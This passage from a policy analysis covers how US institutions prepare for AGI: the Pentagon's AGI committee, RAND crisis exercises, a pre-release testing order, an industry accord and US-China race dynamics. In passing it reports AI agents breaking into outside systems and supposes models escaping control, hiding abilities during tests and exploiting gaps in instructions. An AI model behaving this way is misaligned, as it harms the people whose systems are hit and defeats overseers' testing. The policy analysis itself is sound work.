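AGI will therefore probably arrive after the committee has gone. On the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median wait of 10 years from mid-2026 and the middle spread, the chance that AGI arrives before the mandate ends is about 3%. With a median of 3 years, it is 24%. The committee can still be worthwhile if somebody keeps its plans up to date, but the law doesn't say who. The law also sets no deliverables after the January report, so Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use hearings and briefings to make sure the committee spends its last 11 months putting its findings into practice.

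Political terms also make preparation difficult, because an official who funds it this year takes money from something visible, while the benefit will probably come under a successor. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates are among the earlier ones, gave AGI only a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term.

The AGI report is also one of many that Congress requires from the Pentagon. The number rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, or nearly four a day, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the department's research chief, whose post carries a seat on the committee, described using AI to draft a congressional report in 5 hours that would otherwise take staff 200. That is sensible for routine paperwork, but it would be a bad sign for the AGI report, which is meant to make senior officials think about the subject.

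### Scarce staff

The best evidence on staffing comes from a GAO audit, published in October, of a neighbouring office. In 2022 the Pentagon made that office responsible for ensuring that the military uses AI safely and lawfully. By February 2026 it had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts for this work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

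The audit does not cover the AGI committee, but the responsible-AI staff work under the chief AI officer, who sits on the committee. The committee could also stall as the working council did. The council had a strategy and a list of tasks, but it stopped meeting for most of a year when more urgent work came up. GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter. The AGI committee has a stronger basis in law, but it depends on people with even less spare time.

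The Pentagon's inability to compete with AI companies' salaries is probably part of the explanation, but an organisation of about three million people could find seven more people if its leaders insisted. The department also deliberately cut staff in 2025. According to MeriTalk, it approved about 53,200 applications to resign under a federal scheme and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years because of a hiring freeze. It may not know which skills it has lost. GAO had recommended that the department set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

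To address the shortage, Harrigan's amendment would require at least half of the technical staff working on AGI to have a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would also spend at least 90 days at a time working in leading AI laboratories. The department would have to tell Congress each year how many posts it had filled. Reporting this would take little work and would have revealed the seven vacancies without an audit.

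### Information inside companies

The committee has to analyse the path towards AGI, but the companies building frontier models know much more about it than the department does. Section 1535 gives the committee no power to demand test results or advance notice of a new model. The military is a large customer and can ask for such information when it negotiates contracts, but it depends on a few suppliers. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, uses the example of the Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images and drone footage for the Army. Because Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army, the Army has less reason to develop its own expertise to do the work or judge its risks. An internal Army memo described another battlefield system, built by Palantir, Anduril and others, as a "black box". The Army says it has since dealt with the problems.

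Congress knows even less. In March 2026 six senators wrote to six AI companies to ask about their dealings with the Pentagon and the rules for military use of their products (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). They wrote after the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. A government that wants early warning of AGI needs companies to volunteer bad news, and companies have less reason to do that when they are fighting the government over contracts.

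### What voters reward

Elected officials have a further reason to neglect preparation, because voters may not reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

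The $15 figure doesn't apply to AGI. Floods and storms recur, so researchers can compare the damage in places that prepared with the damage in places that didn't, but AGI has never arrived. The finding about voters probably does apply, and the effect may be stronger. People who live behind a levee can see it hold, but most voters will never hear about a response plan for an AI crisis if it works. Relief may also be harder, because a president can send money to a flooded county, but it isn't clear what a president could send if a capable AI system escaped human control.

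Legislators put Section 1535 in a law of more than 1,200 pages that Congress had to pass anyway, and gave it no budget, so they didn't have to win voters' support for it or raise a tax to pay for it. This helps explain both how the committee came to exist and why it has so few resources.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Governments can find some of these gaps by rehearsing a crisis. By October 2025, the RAND researcher Rich Girven and his colleagues had run 52 "Day After AGI" exercises using nine scenarios, including a cyberattack, economic disruption and AI agents out of human control. In each two-hour session, policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders discuss an unfolding crisis and decide how to respond. The team counts more than 1,400 hours of play, or 13 or 14 players per session.

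In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, China announces that it will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. At the same time, an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants immediate help from Washington. The players have to decide whether to believe the company before they can sensibly decide what to do about China.

RAND ran this scenario six times. Players repeatedly found they lacked a credible way to check the company's claim, an established way of working with frontier laboratories, quick analysis of threats from AI, and the ability to act fast enough. These gaps overlap heavily with the barriers described above. A government with no technical staff and no previous access to the company can't quickly verify a claim of AGI.

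The sessions are weak evidence of how people reason and sometimes falter over AGI, though Girven describes them as a growing body of such evidence. The players lose nothing if they choose badly, and they know that the crisis will end in two hours. People who agree to spend an afternoon on AGI are also likely to take it more seriously than the average official. The writers of a scenario partly determine its lessons. For example, players are bound to want a way to verify AGI in a story about a disputed claim of AGI. Six runs are also too few to show how often a real group of officials would make a particular mistake.

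The exercises are much better evidence about missing plans than about what will happen. If several groups of experienced people ask who can test the company's model and nobody can name an office, the gap is probably real, even if the game is artificial. A single session can reveal a gap as basic as a missing phone number. RAND states its aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the results should be used that way.

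### Actions for any timeline

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' forum at the Capitol on 18 September 2025 looked for "no-regrets" actions. Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu attended, along with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. A fair test of such an action is whether an official who expects AGI in 2060 would still fund it.

Several options on the organisation's list pass easily. Staff who can test AI systems are useful for the models the military is buying now, and war games cost little. Agreeing on definitions costs even less, but it is harder than it sounds. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that leaves governments unable to trust their information, and a third as a system that speeds up AI research. An agency preparing for one of these could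 be unready for the others. The organisation therefore suggests that agencies track specific abilities, such as working alone over long periods or automating research, and agree in advance on observable signs that those abilities are close. This would fill much of the gap left by Section 1535, which has neither a definition nor a trigger.

Other options have drawbacks. The organisation wants secure channels through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". This protection would encourage companies to be candid, but it could also shield careless ones. Both concerns arise in California, where the state sued OpenAI after it disclosed details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A government could promise not to use the report itself as evidence and keep the right to investigate the incident by other means.

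The proposed national coordination centre is harder to justify to someone who expects AGI in 2060, since it would need a permanent staff and might duplicate existing offices. But it is the only item on the list that would make one office responsible for AGI across the whole government. The government could limit the cost by starting with a few people in an existing agency and expanding the team if the agreed signs appear.

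Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" in which the government would build AGI itself. The wartime bomb programme was secret and centrally controlled, whereas AI research is largely open, international and private. Harrigan's amendment would nonetheless have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised, highly secure AGI project. Studying the idea takes few resources, but carrying it out would be the opposite of a no-regrets action because it would bet on a particular timeline and technical approach.

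### Does planning for AGI distract from using existing AI?

Some critics think Washington already pays AGI too much attention. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) describes a *Foreign Policy* article in which two analysts argued that Washington and Silicon Valley are entranced by superintelligence, and that the United States should concentrate on practical uses of AI, as China does. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the *AI 2027* scenario as "speculative science fiction". On domestic policy, the AI Now Institute complains that talk of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of current AI.

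This is a serious argument about where a country invests. Money spent on ever larger models cannot be spent training mechanics to use existing ones, and if AGI is decades away, the country that puts ordinary AI to work will gain more. But it is a poor objection to Section 1535, which orders a few meetings and a report. The same act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption. In May 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users.

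At the Pentagon, adopting AI is more likely to crowd out planning. The responsible-AI council stopped meeting partly because its organisers were writing guidance for current tools. According to Kraus, the department's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress had asked the committee to weigh those risks, but the department published its conclusion before the committee was due to be established.

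The critics are right that planning for AGI takes the deputy secretary's time away from drones and ammunition. If AGI is far off, weekly committee meetings would be hard to defend, but four a year would still take little time. The department's adoption of AI also makes the planning more urgent. Secretary Hegseth has promised to put the world's leading models on all of the department's networks. After that, a much more capable model could reach soldiers as a routine update, so the department would have to decide in advance who checks it first.

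## The White House in 2026: from deregulation to testing before release

The Pentagon had a legal deadline for reporting on AGI, but the White House began 2026 with a policy of not interfering with AI companies. By August, its officials had written a framework for examining frontier models before release and had already forced two models off the market temporarily. One model's ability to hack computers seems to have changed the policy more than years of forecasts, though officials also had other motives.

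### The policy of 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

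By then, the administration had heard plenty of forecasts from company leaders that AGI would arrive within a few years. But expecting AGI soon isn't in itself a reason to regulate. In the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and accuses Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry". For someone who sees AI that way, a shorter timeline can be a reason for fewer rules.

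### Mythos and the turn towards testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, so one company's restrictions could not keep those abilities rare for long.

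Officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering a process in which new models would be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

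Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May in front of the heads of leading technology companies, but he cancelled at the last minute. He and his senior advisers had concerns, and technology executives objected. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for "just a month" of early access instead of 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

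Companies had reason to care about those 60 days. At the five-month doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for cyber tasks, the frontier advances by about 15% in 30 days and 52% in 90, so a company that waited three months would release a noticeably dated product.

### Other explanations for the change

The order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks and never mentions AGI, which is the best evidence that Mythos caused it. If officials had come to believe forecasts of AGI, they would probably have addressed loss of control or unemployment too.

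There are at least three other explanations. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quotes a source who said officials were working on a testing framework before Mythos appeared. But that framework covered models that federal, state and local governments would use. Any large customer might want to test what it buys, which is very different from asking to see models before the public does.

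Officials may also have wanted votes in Congress, where the administration was trying to pass a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. An industry source told The Daily Signal that Democrats became more interested in negotiating after news of possible vetting orders (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). This might explain why the White House was willing to discuss vetting in public, but it doesn't explain why the idea came up in the month after Mythos or why the order concentrated on hacking.

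The third explanation is that the government wanted Mythos for itself. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk weeks before the model appeared, and White House officials were soon looking for ways around that designation so that agencies could use it. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Early access to a model lets a government use it before others can, for attack as well as defence. This motive fits the evidence well, but it also depends on what Mythos could do, so it mostly explains why the demonstration mattered rather than offering a competing explanation.

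Analysts disagree about how much changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls the order a fundamental shift. CSIS concludes that concern about Mythos changed the administration's approach very little, because the order is voluntary and the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. CSIS is right about the text of the order but seems less right about how the government acted over the following month.

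### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the following process with other offices:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
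2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
3. A developer that wants to know whether a model it is building is covered can ask the government.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

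The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The public may therefore wait much longer. The partners could include the operators of power grids or hospitals, who need time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

The order uses measured ability instead of the computing power thresholds used by California and the EU, and officials can change the threshold as models improve without a new law. This approach works equally well whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus or could automate AI research would not be subject to the process unless it was also good at hacking.

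The order also does not specify what happens at the end of the 30 days. It defines the event that triggers a review, but it sets no standard for a model to pass, gives no official the power to stop a release, and expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new money, and the briefing warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of every leading model would attract attackers.

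### Is the framework voluntary?

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could impose requirements as well as make requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed an American company's warning to senior officials about a security weakness that researchers had found. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying.

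Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Commerce Department also withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models after reassessing the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

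Critics on the left and right concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a "de facto involuntary" system and says that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get approval.

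A single intervention could make a voluntary process hard to refuse. Suppose each month without a release costs a company the same amount, and a government angered by a refusal might block its model for six months. Waiting 30 days then costs less on average than refusing if the company puts the chance of a block above one in six. A company could reasonably have put that chance near zero before 12 June but not afterwards, even though the export controls had no formal connection to the order.

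*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* makes a related point about incentives.

 

That essay points out that because the benchmark is secret, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose who gets early access, so a company that takes part may gain favoured customers.

The June arrangements were in one respect harsher than a licence, because a developer could not count on being able to read the rules for approval, learn why it had been refused, or appeal, as a drug company can. The legal basis for the export controls was also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company has exported anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad.

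Yet it is hard to reject the government's basic claim that it may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review, so that a president cannot secretly use that power against a company he dislikes. That arrangement is better, though passing a law would take longer than the seven or eight weeks between the Mythos announcement and the order.

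*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, defends the voluntary framework as a "workable starting point". The strongest argument for the framework is that the government could begin examining models at once, learn which tests were useful, and leave Congress to write permanent rules later. But people outside the process can learn from it only if information about it is public.

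### Secret criteria and a single judge

Officials finished the framework in early August. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its institute depends on companies' cooperation.

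Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Officials could still publish the rules of the process, such as how long a review takes, who can appeal and what makes a hospital or a bank a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The NSA also has interests of its own, since it breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence and may have uses for a flaw that a model discovers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, though he attributes this more to hurried improvisation than to malice.

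The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the government agencies that sponsor them, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of OpenAI. They could still catch technical errors, but Congress would need its own auditors to see the results in order to find political errors.

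### The accord of 29 September

During the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems or took other unintended actions. These incidents were stronger evidence of danger than Mythos had been in April, because the harm had already happened, but the federal response was milder.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. They were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

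The page-long accord allows for later "laws and regulations", and its signatories understood it differently. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle AI.

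Outside audits add useful oversight if the auditors can see internal records and publish what they find. But the accord has no penalties, and a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The accord also has no threshold at which a company must do more, so a company's commitments are the same whether its next model is harmless or can take over a power grid.

A demonstration of Mythos's hacking ability led to an executive order and export controls, while actual break-ins led to a pledge. One likely reason is that the government already had agencies and laws for keeping weapons from foreign enemies. When an American company's model acts on its own, there is no foreign enemy behind it and no agency is obviously in charge. Governments seem to respond most to evidence of danger when some office already has the job of dealing with it. Another likely reason is that the companies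 were investing enormous sums in an economy that Trump was praising five weeks before the midterm elections.

### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, which had agreements to examine the companies' models, is the obvious office to check their promises. Its name changed in the autumn from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

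The June order gave the centre no role of its own. Commerce is one of several departments the lead agencies must consult, and the order gave the NSA the power to designate models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. By November the centre was a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

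Some closeness to the White House is useful because a testing team that finds something alarming needs a president who will listen. Britain's institute is also part of a government department. Closeness becomes dangerous when political staff can influence the findings. An administration could then delay the model of a company it was fighting in court, or approve a friendly company's model after a bad result. Informal reporting makes such interference harder to detect because it leaves fewer records.

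Publishing results is the main protection, because other researchers can check them against their own. The centre's failure to publish is therefore more worrying than its position within government. It also deprives the rest of government of evidence. British ministers could cite their institute's measurements in Parliament, while members of Congress who want to know how quickly AI is improving have to rely more on AI companies.

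### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

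The order changed very little else. It defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Even a spam filter is therefore super intelligence in a new federal report. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in statute. A draft has no legal force by itself, so the old definition remains until Congress changes it.

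Trump's renaming order adopted the word "superintelligence" but did not shorten the government's deadlines, fund its testing centre or decide who could order a shutdown. A government that believed superintelligence in the researchers' sense was close would presumably have done all three, so Trump probably does not expect it soon.

Governments can also act without naming an arrival date, as the 2022 memorandum on quantum code-breaking did when it committed agencies to years of work in case a capable machine was built. A better test of what officials believe is what they would have to pay or give up if they were wrong. Changing a letterhead is weak evidence by that test because it costs almost nothing whenever AGI arrives.

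The new name could still cause trouble. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a federal bill that copied its wording might now appear to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. Anyone searching government records for plans about superintelligence will also find routine documents about AI. One benefit is that officials discussing systems beyond human ability will have to describe the abilities they mean.

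### Limits tied to measured capability

The June order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a government that wanted to limit AI in general by capability instead of by date would need a broader measure. A laboratory whose next model scored above a set level on it would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the actual continuations the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

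exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is an appealing measure because it doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities will prove dangerous. The NSA's benchmark can detect only the hacking skills that its designers thought to test. Predicting a wide range of text well takes many kinds of knowledge, so perplexity might reveal a general advance that no specialised test was designed to detect. Developers can also calculate it during training, before a model has users.

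But a limit on perplexity could push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at long tasks such as breaking into a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit gaps in its instructions, and the limit could increase that risk too.

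A marked fall in perplexity would be more useful as a reason to run a full set of specialised tests than as a reason to restrict a model. Officials could base any restriction on the test results. Someone outside the laboratories would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, because laboratories that agreed on the limits among themselves would have an interest in choosing limits they could all meet.

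### Dangers that give no warning

The administration had opposed almost every kind of federal oversight for 15 months, but within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, its officials were discussing a process modelled on drug approval. This supports the view that a demonstrated capability can sway a government that forecasts did not. It is only one case, though, and the summer's incidents show that evidence of harm doesn't always have the same effect.

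Mythos was an unusually convenient warning because tests revealed the ability before anyone used it to cause a disaster, Anthropic chose to announce it and hold the model back, and engineers could reduce the danger by fixing software. A different company might have released the model first and learned of its abilities only after people had been harmed.

The government took about four months to go from the April announcement to a finished framework, even though the testing centre and several of its agreements with companies already existed. That may be close to the fastest response one can expect. If the British institute's trend continued, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete grew by about 74% in that time. Waiting for the first sign of a danger works only if the government can then respond before the first serious harm.

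Some dangers may leave a much shorter gap, or none. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability until after its release. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months before offering it to the government, and the June order would not require the company to tell anyone. If a model helped someone release a new pathogen, the first public demonstration of that ability could be the outbreak, and a software update could not undo the harm to people.

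A government has to take the chance of these dangers seriously and act before it has proof, even without a confident date for AGI. The White House refused to do this in 2025. A government can also try to get warnings earlier by testing models while companies are still using them internally and by searching for abilities that nobody has reported. That work needs experienced staff, a leader and the freedom to publish findings. In November, the federal testing centre had no permanent leader and was publishing nothing.

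## The United States and China: acting on a rival's timeline

The Trump administration opposed safety rules in 2025 partly because it saw AI as a race with adversaries, above all China. A government that thinks this way has to estimate when its rival might reach AGI as well as when its own companies will, and it usually knows less about the rival. It may lose a large economic and military advantage if its estimate for the rival is too late, or start a race when no one else was racing if the estimate is too early.

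### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose. It defined AGI strictly, as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but said little about how to build them. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

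The evidence for a race was thin. The commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but it was comparing emerging technologies in general, with each country ahead in some of them. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued from history that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That history is as much a reason to use a new technology widely as to invent it first, and neither it nor the commission's comparison shows that China had an AGI programme to beat.

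The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model for acting on a rival's timeline. American scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued with almost all of its staff. A programme that starts because of a rival's timeline gains money, people and other purposes, so it may well continue after the timeline proves wrong.

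Congress has not created the AGI programme and has settled for the Pentagon committee and its report. Companies kept developing AI with private money, the administration removed rules it thought would slow them down, and the Commerce Department limited the chips China could buy. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

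### What China's government says it wants

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017. The plan's best-known goal, as the Centre for Future Generations summarises it, is to lead the world in AI by 2030. China is also hurrying to make more of its AI supply chain at home.

Leading in AI need not mean reaching AGI first. In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with systems well short of AGI.

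Chinese leaders have said much less about AGI, and translation makes their remarks harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and to guard against its risks. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT had come out only five months earlier, the second reading is at least plausible. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and asked for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies.

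### Is China racing for AGI?

People who think China is racing to build AGI can point to its companies. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba have both named AGI as their goal, and the state supports the chips, data centres and engineering schools they would need to reach it. A secret government programme also wouldn't appear in a published State Council plan. Sceptics reply that governments reveal their priorities in the targets they set for officials, and China's targets are about adopting AI.

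Chip purchases give some indirect evidence of how soon China expects AGI. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can get under licence, while China tries to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have good reason to buy every H200 it could and leave self-sufficiency for later, while one that expected a longer contest might accept a slower start.

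An intelligence analyst advising a minister should caution against relying much on Bessent's statement, because he was defending his own government's chip policy. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict further only that week.

On the public evidence, China's government wants to lead in AI and lets its companies pursue AGI, but has not organised the state around reaching it first. That could change quickly, since a crash programme could use the same chips and engineers. An analyst in Beijing asking the same question about the United States would find more to worry about: an official recommendation to race, a presidential order about supremacy, and a government that now calls all AI "super intelligence".

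### How a forecast can speed up a race

A government that believes AGI is near may spend more on it and remove rules that slow its companies down. If this works, AGI arrives sooner. The rival sees the spending, suspects that the first government knows something it doesn't, and does the same. The first government can then cite the rival's reaction as proof that it was right to hurry.

Even a modest change of pace can have a large effect on safety. In the earlier example of a measure that takes five years to build, AGI had a 24% chance of arriving first, assuming a median wait of 10 years and the middling spread. If a race makes progress 25% faster throughout, the median wait falls to 8 years and the chance rises to 32%. If the race doubles the pace, the chance rises to 50%. This calculation leaves out the time that competing developers may cut from testing.

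But government money may add little when private companies are already investing as fast as they can get chips and electricity. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can also lead to calls to slow down. Von der Leyen cited company leaders' alarm as a reason to do so. Whether a short timeline makes a government hurry depends on what it thinks AGI would do for the country that builds it and what it expects its rival to do.

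### A two-player example

Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to rush. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each pair lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Second country is careful | Second country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **First country rushes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do best if both are careful, because AGI then arrives more safely, though later. A country that is careful while the other rushes gets nothing. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

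If *p* is the chance that the other country rushes, being careful yields 10(1 − *p*) on average and rushing yields 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Being careful is better if *p* is below one third.

Suppose that leaders who are convinced AGI is near always rush, while other leaders choose the option with the higher expected payoff. If a country in the second group sees a 20% chance that its rival is convinced, and expects it to be careful otherwise, its expected payoff is 8 from being careful and 7.2 from rushing, so it is careful. If it raises that chance to 50%, the payoffs become 5 and 6, so it rushes even though its own forecast of AGI hasn't changed.

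A race can begin even when neither country expects AGI soon. Suppose Washington and Beijing both think it is far off, and Washington knows what Beijing thinks, but Beijing sees a 40% chance that Washington is convinced AGI is near. Even if Washington would rush only when convinced, Beijing can expect 6 from being careful and 6.4 from rushing, so it rushes. Washington foresees this and rushes too, because it would get 4 from rushing and 0 from being careful. Each gets 4 instead of 10 because Beijing was unsure of Washington's timeline.

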